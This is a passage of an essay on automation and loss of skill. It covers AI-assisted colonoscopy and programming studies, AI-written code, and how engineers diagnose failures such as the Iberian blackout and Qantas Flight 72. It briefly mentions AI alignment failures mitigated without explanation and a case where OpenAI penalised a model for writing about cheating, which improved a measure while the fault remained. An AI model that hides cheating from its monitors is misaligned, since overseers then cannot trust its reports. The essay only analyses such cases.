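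Monitoring a machine is difficult because people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Automatic controls can also compensate for a growing fault, so that nothing looks wrong until the controls reach their limit.

Taking over is harder still. Operators need practised skills and knowledge they can recall quickly, and both depend on frequent use, which operators don't get when the machine does all the routine work. They also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over from a failed controller has no such time. The failure also means the situation is probably unusual and calls for more skill than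 the routine work did.

The problem gets worse with each generation. Bainbridge pointed out that the operators of her day had learned their trade by running plants manually, and that automated plants relied on this experience, which the operators' successors would lack. Her final irony was that the most successful automatic systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

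She suggested that operators should run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can reproduce only the faults its makers know about, so it may prepare operators well for a pump that stops but much less well for a combination of faults that nobody has imagined.

A study of airline pilots fits part of this argument. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still handle the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised flying by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small, and it didn't test the same pilots before they became used to automation. If the result holds generally, diagnostic skill may fade faster than the physical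 skills people usually worry about losing.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Bainbridge wrote about control rooms, but some of the best recent data come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without this help once they were used to it.

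Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The nineteen doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

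The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients differed between the two periods and that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found an effect, but they could adjust only for factors that had been recorded.

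Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have started to look less actively rather than lost their skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their examinations without AI after the change, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking growths for them.

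A Norwegian trial supports this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for changes in the patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

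Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A habit of looking less carefully could explain both results if it wears off once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial is also precise enough to be evidence against a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors. The odds of finding a polyp after AI use were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The evidence is weaker for the inexperienced doctors because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

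Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. The doctors may have improved with experience during that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

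All these studies also measured detection, which is only the first step in dealing with a failure. A doctor can spot a growth without working out why it is there. A lapse in attention could make someone miss a fault, but it would not stop them from diagnosing it once an alarm went off.

### Programmers who learn with AI

The Polish doctors had learned their skill before AI arrived. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is named after a different problem, in which beginners rely on AI so early that they never acquire the skill. Bainbridge made the same point about the next generation of operators.

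Shen and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial with 52 programmers (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). Both researchers worked with Anthropic, which sells AI tools to programmers and so had no obvious interest in a bad result. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

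The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. Because the sample was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. Everyone with AI finished the second task, but four people without it did not.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked participants to identify and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so this result needs confirmation. They plausibly suggest that people in the AI group had less practice at debugging because their code usually worked. The typical participant with AI ran into only one error during the tasks, while the typical participant without AI ran into three and had to resolve them alone.

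How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
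| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% |

The people who left the debugging to the AI scored lowest and were also the slowest. But the groups were very small, and the participants chose their own methods. Weaker programmers may have been more likely to ask for help with errors, in which case relying on the AI would be a sign of their difficulties and not the cause.

The trial measured what people remembered within about an hour, not what they could do after a year in a job. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, already an old model, and answered questions in a chat window. Newer agents do more of the work themselves, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further. More than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although The Next Web calls them mostly junior. People without AI did better at every level of experience, so beginners may not be the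 only ones affected.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled studies repeatedly find that people perform better with AI but the same or worse once it is gone, depending on how they use it. It cautions that this does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure learning but involve few people, while companies' usage data cover millions of people but record only what they did with the tool. In medicine, researchers warned in 2026 that trainees might never develop clinical reasoning, but The Next Web reports that they found no direct evidence of this from medical training.

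Programmers have mixed experiences of learning with AI. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), 119 survey respondents, an overwhelming majority, said they used AI to learn new technologies, but many found the technologies harder to understand this way. These reports are weak evidence about skill, because people often misjudge how much they have learned.

### Code that few people have read

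It is no longer safe to assume, as Naur did, that somebody wrote the program and so built a theory of it. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and in April 2026 it put the share at 75%. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems in May 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put his company's share at up to 30% in April 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt*.

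The companies calculated these figures themselves and may have counted differently. The shares also do not measure how well anybody understands the code. Google says its engineers approve what the AI writes, but approval can mean anything from an hour of study to a glance at the test results. An engineer who designed a feature in detail and had an AI type it out may understand it as well as if she had written every line.

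The port of Bun gives an idea of the possible scale. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in 2025. In 2026, AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. If a careful reader can get through 400 lines an hour, reading that much code once would take about 1,340 hours, or eight months of full-time work, so the engineer cannot have read it all in 11 days.

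But a translated program is much easier to diagnose than a new program of the same size would be if it had no original and no designer. Engineers can run the original and the translation on the same input and look for differences, as the cosmologists did with CLASS and CAMB. The people who designed Bun also know why it has each of its parts, and much of that knowledge should apply to the new version. A fault introduced by the translation, such as a mistake in how the new code manages memory, would be harder to diagnose if it had no effect in any test.

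Some engineers call this gap "comprehension debt". The Hindustan Times article describes it as a state in which no engineer fully understands the system when a new kind of failure occurs. The article appeared during the Microsoft outage of November 2026, but Microsoft has not attributed that outage to AI-written code. In March, Marcus's *A spate of outages, including incidents tied to the use of AI* had cited a Financial Times report that Amazon's engineers had met to discuss AI-related outages. Neither case shows that engineers were slow to find a fault because they had not written the code.

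Long before AI could program, most engineers at large companies worked on code written by somebody else, often somebody who had left. The new risk with AI-written code is that there may never have been a person to ask about it.

### Fewer maintainers, or busier ones

After the outages of November 2026, some commentators blamed a loss of experienced staff. Kalle Lyytinen, who studies digital innovation at Case Western Reserve University, said that companies were employing fewer and fewer people to maintain their systems and replacing some of them with AI. In Boursorama's *Vétusté, complexité et IA, le cocktail derrière les pannes en série* (2026), he argues that AI models often lack an understanding of the whole system. He does not think they can replace the very few technicians who can find the source of a problem and repair it.

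The Hindustan Times opinion column *Microsoft to FAA outage highlights the perils* blames layoffs, outsourcing and early retirement for the loss of engineers who know why a system was built a particular way, and adds that companies rarely write this knowledge down. Both claims are plausible, but the column gives no figures linking staff cuts to a particular outage.

Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) argues instead that companies have the right people but give them too much to do. AI has made security flaws much easier to find, and Microsoft's security release for November 2026 addressed 1,235 of them, up from 63 a year earlier. The staff who fix them also have to finish older projects and deliver new AI products. Each demand has a different manager, and often nobody decides which comes first, so testing suffers. The writer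 has no inside knowledge of the outages and bases this view on working with technology executives.

Lost skill and overwork would look much the same from outside, because both lead to bad changes and slow repairs. To tell them apart, a company could give its engineers plenty of time to diagnose an old, difficult failure. If they succeeded, overwork would be the more likely problem. Overwork could also cause the loss of skill, since engineers with no spare time cannot teach their successors.

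The two largest outages don't clearly support the claim that nobody was left who could find the fault. People identified the fault in Microsoft's outage in less than a day and traced the ground stop to El Dorado within hours. However, a company with only one person who can find such faults may be close to having none.

### What specialists and tools make possible

Specialisation also lets people find faults that others would miss. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logging in to a test computer took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a widely used set of tools for compressing data, and discovered that somebody had hidden a backdoor in it. Most people would have ignored the delay, but Freund was measuring the database's performance and was used to looking for small, unexplained delays.

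But Freund was not a security specialist, and he found the backdoor by following the evidence out of the database and into software that was not his job. At a company where every engineer stopped at the edge of their own system, somebody equally observant might not have found it. Asimov's Calvin had the opposite problem, since her general method was of little use on Machines as specialised as those that ran the economy. An investigation probably needs both specialists and people who will look beyond their own speciality.

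Another reply to Bainbridge is that tools have always replaced skills, usually to everyone's benefit. Few programmers can read the instructions a processor carries out, because compilers produce them reliably. Automation can also reduce harm overall even if it makes people worse at handling emergencies. Suppose operators face 100 emergencies a year and mishandle 2% of them. If automation cuts the number of emergencies to five, and lack of practice makes operators mishandle 20% of those, disasters still fall from two a year to one.

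This argument holds as long as the tool is reliable and somebody can still investigate when it fails. Not everyone needs the old skill, since a few engineers who understood compilers were enough when Anthropic's compiler sometimes dropped the most probable word. However, a company can easily cut such a group too far, because the cuts save money every year until the group is needed. AI-written code also differs from a compiler's output. A compiler follows fixed rules, and engineers can compare its output with the program they gave it, whereas an AI model often starts from a short English description that leaves most decisions open.

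AI may also help replace what people have lost. Much of the work of joining a team is reading old code and asking what it does, and a model can answer those questions at any hour, even about programs whose authors left long ago. Models can also find faults in code, as Opus 4.7 did in Claude Code. The participants who scored highest in the Trio trial also used AI to explain code, although there were only two of them.

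Naur would probably reply that the code records what its programmers decided but not the alternatives they rejected, so a model can only guess at their reasons. This is true of old programs with no other records. For new ones, companies could keep the engineers' instructions to the AI, the versions they rejected and the discussions behind each choice, which is more than most teams have ever written down. An engineer could then ask the model why a part exists and what would happen without it, remove that part from a test copy, and see whether the model was right.

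## Repair without explanation, and failures never explained

Engineers often repair a system without finding out why it failed. They restart a server, swap a component or restore last week's software, and the trouble stops. They may have no choice if no human can diagnose the failure. That could mean that no single person can, that experts can't do it in time, that people need a machine's help, or that no obtainable evidence would be enough. A blackout in Spain and Portugal and an accident on an Australian airliner are good cases for testing all four meanings.

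### The Iberian blackout

Shortly after 12.30 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, and Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Engineers restored power in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Hydroelectric stations and the links to France and Morocco helped, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators.

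The explanation took much longer. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, was still setting up an expert panel a week later. The panel of 45 experts published the sequence of events on 3 October in ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). The panel, which had grown to 49 members, published its final report on 20 March 2026, nearly eleven months after the blackout.

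ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides for the press briefing, gives the aim as finding the blackout's "root causes". The panel concluded that many causes had interacted: oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in voltage regulation, rapid cuts in output, generators disconnecting, and uneven ability to stabilise the grid.

Reactive power flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment without delivering any energy. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which pushes the voltage up, and power stations can absorb it to bring the voltage down. If the voltage gets too high, generators disconnect to prevent damage. But a generator that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power and leaves the lines more lightly loaded. The voltage then rises further, and more generators disconnect.

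Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. The operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, and both steps raised the voltage. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while the limit in most of Europe is 420. The voltage could therefore be within Spanish limits but close to the level at which generators disconnect.

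The panel's sequence of events had a gap in the last minute before the first large generators disconnected. Demand on the local networks seemed to rise by about 317 megawatts. Small solar installations, mostly on roofs, may have switched themselves off, or people may have used more electricity. Nobody had measurements detailed enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

Investigators agree that the grid failed because nobody controlled the rising voltage. *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (The Citizen, 2026) reports that the panel called this a "key" factor. Investigators disagree about who should have controlled it. In June 2025, Spain's government blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for scheduling too few conventional power stations that could absorb reactive power. It also blamed some of those stations for absorbing less than the rules required. Red Eléctrica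 blamed the stations, while their owners blamed Red Eléctrica's planning.

People also disagree about the role of renewable energy. Critics of Spain's plan to close its nuclear stations said the country relied too heavily on wind and solar power, but the government denied this. According to Digital Substation, the final report attributes the failure to voltage management rather than to any technology. Most Spanish wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, but the rules at the time did not require them to. People who want to change the rules and people who want to keep the nuclear stations can therefore accept the same facts and name different causes.

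The blackout was too complicated for one person to diagnose, and nobody could have diagnosed it in 90 seconds. But people did explain most of it, so it doesn't support a stronger claim. They used computer simulations, whose assumptions engineers can check. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which used an AI reader, depended more heavily on machines.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped, even though neither pilot had touched the controls. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for three years and published its final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008*, in 2011.

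The aircraft had three units that measured its speed, altitude and position in the air. Each also supplied the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls, so the flight computers lower the nose automatically.

At 12.40 p.m. local time, unit 1 began to mix brief wrong values, or "spikes", with its correct ones, and it marked the wrong air data as valid. The autopilot disconnected. The pilots received false warnings that the aircraft was stalling and that it was flying too fast.

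The flight computers were supposed to filter out false readings. They compared the angles from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the others, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings as valid. This worked for a single short spike, which ended within the 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when that time was up, the computers accepted it.

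At 12.42 the computers averaged a spike of 50.6 degrees with a normal reading of a degree or two, got about 26 degrees, and lowered the nose to escape a stall that did not exist. Their command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The nose dropped again less than three minutes later, less sharply, and the pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

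The pilots had two minutes between the first spike and the first drop. They could have prevented the drop only by switching off the part of unit 1 that supplied air data. They received no message to do this, and the ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect most crews to do it in time.

For most measurements, the A330's computers used the middle of the three values, a method that would have ignored one faulty unit. Airbus chose an average for the angle of attack because of where the sensors sat. Flight tests in the early 1990s revealed a problem with the first version of the calculation, and Airbus's correction introduced the flaw. Cook warns about this kind of remedy. The flaw is not known to have caused any other such drop in more than 28 million flight hours.

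### A unit that passed its tests

Investigators worked out why the nose dropped, and Airbus confirmed their explanation in simulations, but the investigators could not explain why unit 1 had produced the spikes. They traced the spikes to the unit's processor module, which probably gave values the labels of other measurements, so that an altitude, for example, might be sent out labelled as an angle.

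The unit's fault memory had recorded no faults from the flight and had missed some routine entries. Six organisations, including the manufacturers and the American and French investigators, agreed on a series of tests and left those that might destroy evidence until last. Engineers examined the unit under a microscope and with X-rays, ran a maintenance test with 177 parts, and exposed it to heat and electromagnetic interference. They found a few small problems that they judged irrelevant, but never reproduced the spikes.

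The ATSB concluded that a software fault, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference were all unlikely triggers. Many people suspected a naval radio station near Learmonth, but the signals reaching the aircraft were far below the level the unit could tolerate. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip and changed a stored value, but there was too little evidence to confirm this or rule it out.

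The same failure is known to have occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, twice in this unit. More than 8,000 units of the model were in service. If each had been equally likely to fail, the chance of any two of the three failures occurring in the same unit would have been about 1 in 2,700. This unit therefore probably had a slight weakness of its own, which some rare trigger exposed.

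The spikes are almost an example of a fault that nobody could diagnose with any obtainable evidence. A laboratory could have fired particles at the unit to see whether it produced the same spikes, but the investigators did not consider this practicable. Reproducing the spikes would have shown that a particle could cause the failure, but not that one had caused it over Western Australia. The unit worked normally after somebody switched it off and on again, so the best evidence had probably been lost before the tests began.

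Airbus made the aircraft safe anyway. Within eight days, it told pilots to switch off any unit that showed these symptoms. In December 2008, another Qantas A330 had the same failure in a different unit, and the crew switched off its air data after 28 seconds. The flight controls were unaffected. Airbus then rewrote the software to remove the 1.2-second wait and to reject a unit with erratic readings for the rest of the flight. The ATSB's shorter summary, *In-flight upset* (2011), says passengers can be confident that the same type of accident will not happen again.

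This confidence seems justified, because the new software doesn't depend on why a unit sends spikes. But the repair did rely on knowing exactly how a spike could lower the nose, which let engineers prevent that effect without knowing what caused the spikes.

### "No fault found"

The unit had already caused false warnings on the same aircraft in September 2006, for 30 minutes, until the pilots switched it off. Maintenance staff realigned and tested it, found no problem, and left it in service. The ATSB thought the staff had good reasons not to investigate further, since faults in single units are common and this one had not affected the flight controls.

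Maintenance engineers label such cases "no fault found", and the label is common. The journalist Terence Hardeman reported that British Airways gave a rate of 38% in September 1995 for electronic units it had removed as apparently defective, at a cost of £34 million a year. Thai Airways gave a rate of more than 50%. *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) reports that most aircraft-electronics engineers estimate 30 to 50%. Field Service USA's *Lockheed Martin's Solution for Intermittent Fault Detection* quotes an April 2019 US Defense Department memo that gives "up to 50%" for electronic components.

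These figures include working units, so the share of electronic failures that nobody can diagnose could be below half. Khan and colleagues explain that a mechanic in a hurry may replace three units because this is quicker than finding the faulty one. The aircraft works again, and the workshop then finds one faulty unit and two good ones. The no-fault-found rate is 67%, even though the workshop has found the only fault. In other cases, the fault is a loose connection on the aircraft, or it appears only in conditions that the workshop's test does not recreate.

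The label "no fault found" covers both healthy units, which should be returned to service, and units with intermittent faults, which may be dangerous to return. Khan and colleagues report that some British engineers would prefer "fault not found", because "no fault found" suggests that there was nothing to find.

### Restoring service without a diagnosis

Some computer scientists think engineers should worry less about explaining failures and more about recovering from them. David Patterson and colleagues made this case in *Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002). They treated hardware faults, software faults and operators' mistakes as inevitable, and said designers should learn to cope with them.

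If a system runs for an average time *F* before it fails and takes an average time *R* to recover, it is available for a fraction *F*/(*F* + *R*) of the time. A service that fails every 1,000 hours and takes ten hours to recover is available 99.0% of the time. Engineers can raise this to 99.9% by making failures ten times rarer or recovery ten times faster. Faster recovery is often easier to achieve, and it also helps with faults that nobody has discovered.

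Restarting works because it returns a program to the state its designers have tested most. In 1985, Jim Gray of the computer maker Tandem examined 132 software faults from error logs and judged that all but one were of a kind that usually disappears on a second attempt. George Candea and colleagues later divided a satellite ground station's software into parts that could restart separately, which made recovery about four times faster.

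Engineers can also go back to an earlier version, as Anthropic did with its compiler change, or isolate the source of the trouble, as L3Harris did when it blocked two sites during the ground stop. They can also install duplicates, as on the A330, whose units sometimes stopped sending data, which engineers called "dozing". The manufacturer identified about 100 cases a year in 2008 and 2009 and never found the cause. But a unit that sends no data is easy to detect, so the aircraft used the other two.

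AI developers can also repair models without an explanation. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which automated researchers, AI agents that carry out research themselves, mitigated ten alignment failures. An alignment failure is a way a model behaves against its developers' intentions, and mitigating one means making it rarer or less harmful. Training on examples of better behaviour can do this without anyone learning why the bad behaviour arose, so the mitigations alone don't show that all ten failures were explained.

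An explanation would have to identify a cause, such as a particular set of training examples, and predict what would happen if the developers trained the model without it. The difference between repair and explanation matters because a measure can improve while the fault remains, as happened when OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating.

### What can go wrong after the repair

A fault that nobody has explained can come back in worse circumstances. The unit on Flight 72 recovered completely after the pilots switched it off in 2006, and its recovery gave no sign that it would injure people two years later.

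Restarting can also clear the memory that might have shown what went wrong. Engineers can save a copy first, but that takes time while users are waiting. An organisation that always restarts immediately may have the same failure repeatedly without learning more about it.

Duplicates help only if they don't fail together. The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical navigation units when it first flew in 1996. Both ran software from the slower Ariane 4, and in both a number grew too large for the space the programmers had allowed for it. The backup failed first, the main unit followed a fraction of a second later, and the rocket broke up about forty seconds after launch. A third copy would have failed in the same way. On Flight 72, the three measuring units did not all fail, but extra flight computers running the same calculation would not have helped.

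It is also hard to know when a system is safe to use again. Suppose Airbus had relied on flight experience alone to show that its new software was safe. The old software had caused one accident in about 28 million flight hours. At that rate, an unrepaired fleet would have a 5% chance of flying 84 million hours without another. These aircraft had taken about 17 years to fly the first 28 million. Airbus could be confident much sooner because it understood the flaw and could test the new calculation against it.

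When a failure isn't fully explained, people can still allow a wider safety margin. After the blackout, Red Eléctrica kept more gas-fired stations running to help control the voltage, which made electricity more expensive. This was sensible, but it is hard to decide when to stop paying for such a precaution if nobody knows how much of it is necessary.

The case for recovery is strongest when failures are frequent, do little damage and can be reversed. A company whose web servers restart a hundred times a day can learn within a week whether a change has helped. For aircraft and power grids, where one failure can be a disaster, recovery gives engineers time to find an explanation but does not remove the need for one.

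### Keeping a system diagnosable

Designers can make a later diagnosis easier, though every method costs something.

Dividing a system into modules lets engineers switch off or restart one part and see what changes. The A330's pilots could reject one unit's air data and keep everything else. Software modules have to store their data somewhere that survives a restart, which can slow each request. Modules help less when the problem is in how they interact, as it was on the Iberian grid.

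A recorder should be independent of the equipment it monitors. The faulty unit's memory held no record of the spikes, and investigators knew about them because the aircraft had separate recorders. For several measurements, the main flight recorder switched to another unit as soon as unit 1 marked its data as invalid. The airline's maintenance recorder kept recording data from unit 1 and captured far more of the failure. Investigators need a record of bad data even when designers want the system to ignore it. Qantas and its subsidiary Jetstar later changed the wiring and software on their A330s to record more from unit 1.

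Built-in tests can slow down the equipment they protect. The manufacturer tried adding a test that compared the labels and values the unit sent out with those it should have sent. This test would have caught the spikes, but it interfered with the unit's most frequent tasks, so the manufacturer made an existing test more sensitive instead.

Logs are useful only if people keep them long enough and record the right details. The traces of a dozing failure disappeared from a unit's memory within about a week of normal flying. Airlines' maintenance databases usually recorded which aircraft had a problem but not which unit, which made it hard to follow a troublesome unit from one aircraft to another. Investigators also could not find out how many other units contained chips from the same batches as the two that had failed. The ATSB recommended recording both the unit and its chip batches, but admitted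 that better records of the unit's history would not have prevented the accident, because its earlier faults were neither frequent nor strange enough to stand out.

Simpler designs are easier to check before anything fails. Rudin's argument for readable models applies to ordinary software too. The ATSB thought Airbus's engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each mode of the calculation, and especially in the change from one mode to another. Engineers can realistically do this for one small calculation, but not for a whole flight-control system. Simplicity can also conflict with other aims, as it did when Airbus gave up the middle value for the angle of attack.

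Finally, engineers can introduce a change in stages, which limits the damage and leaves an unchanged group for comparison. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. If CrowdStrike had started with one machine in a hundred, the number might have been nearer 85,000. The company has since adopted staged releases. Staging delays a change for some customers, and with security software this means they wait longer for protection against new attacks.

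Staging works best for faults that appear quickly. Microsoft's faulty gateway fix ran for more than three months before the outage, and few companies would wait that long between stages.
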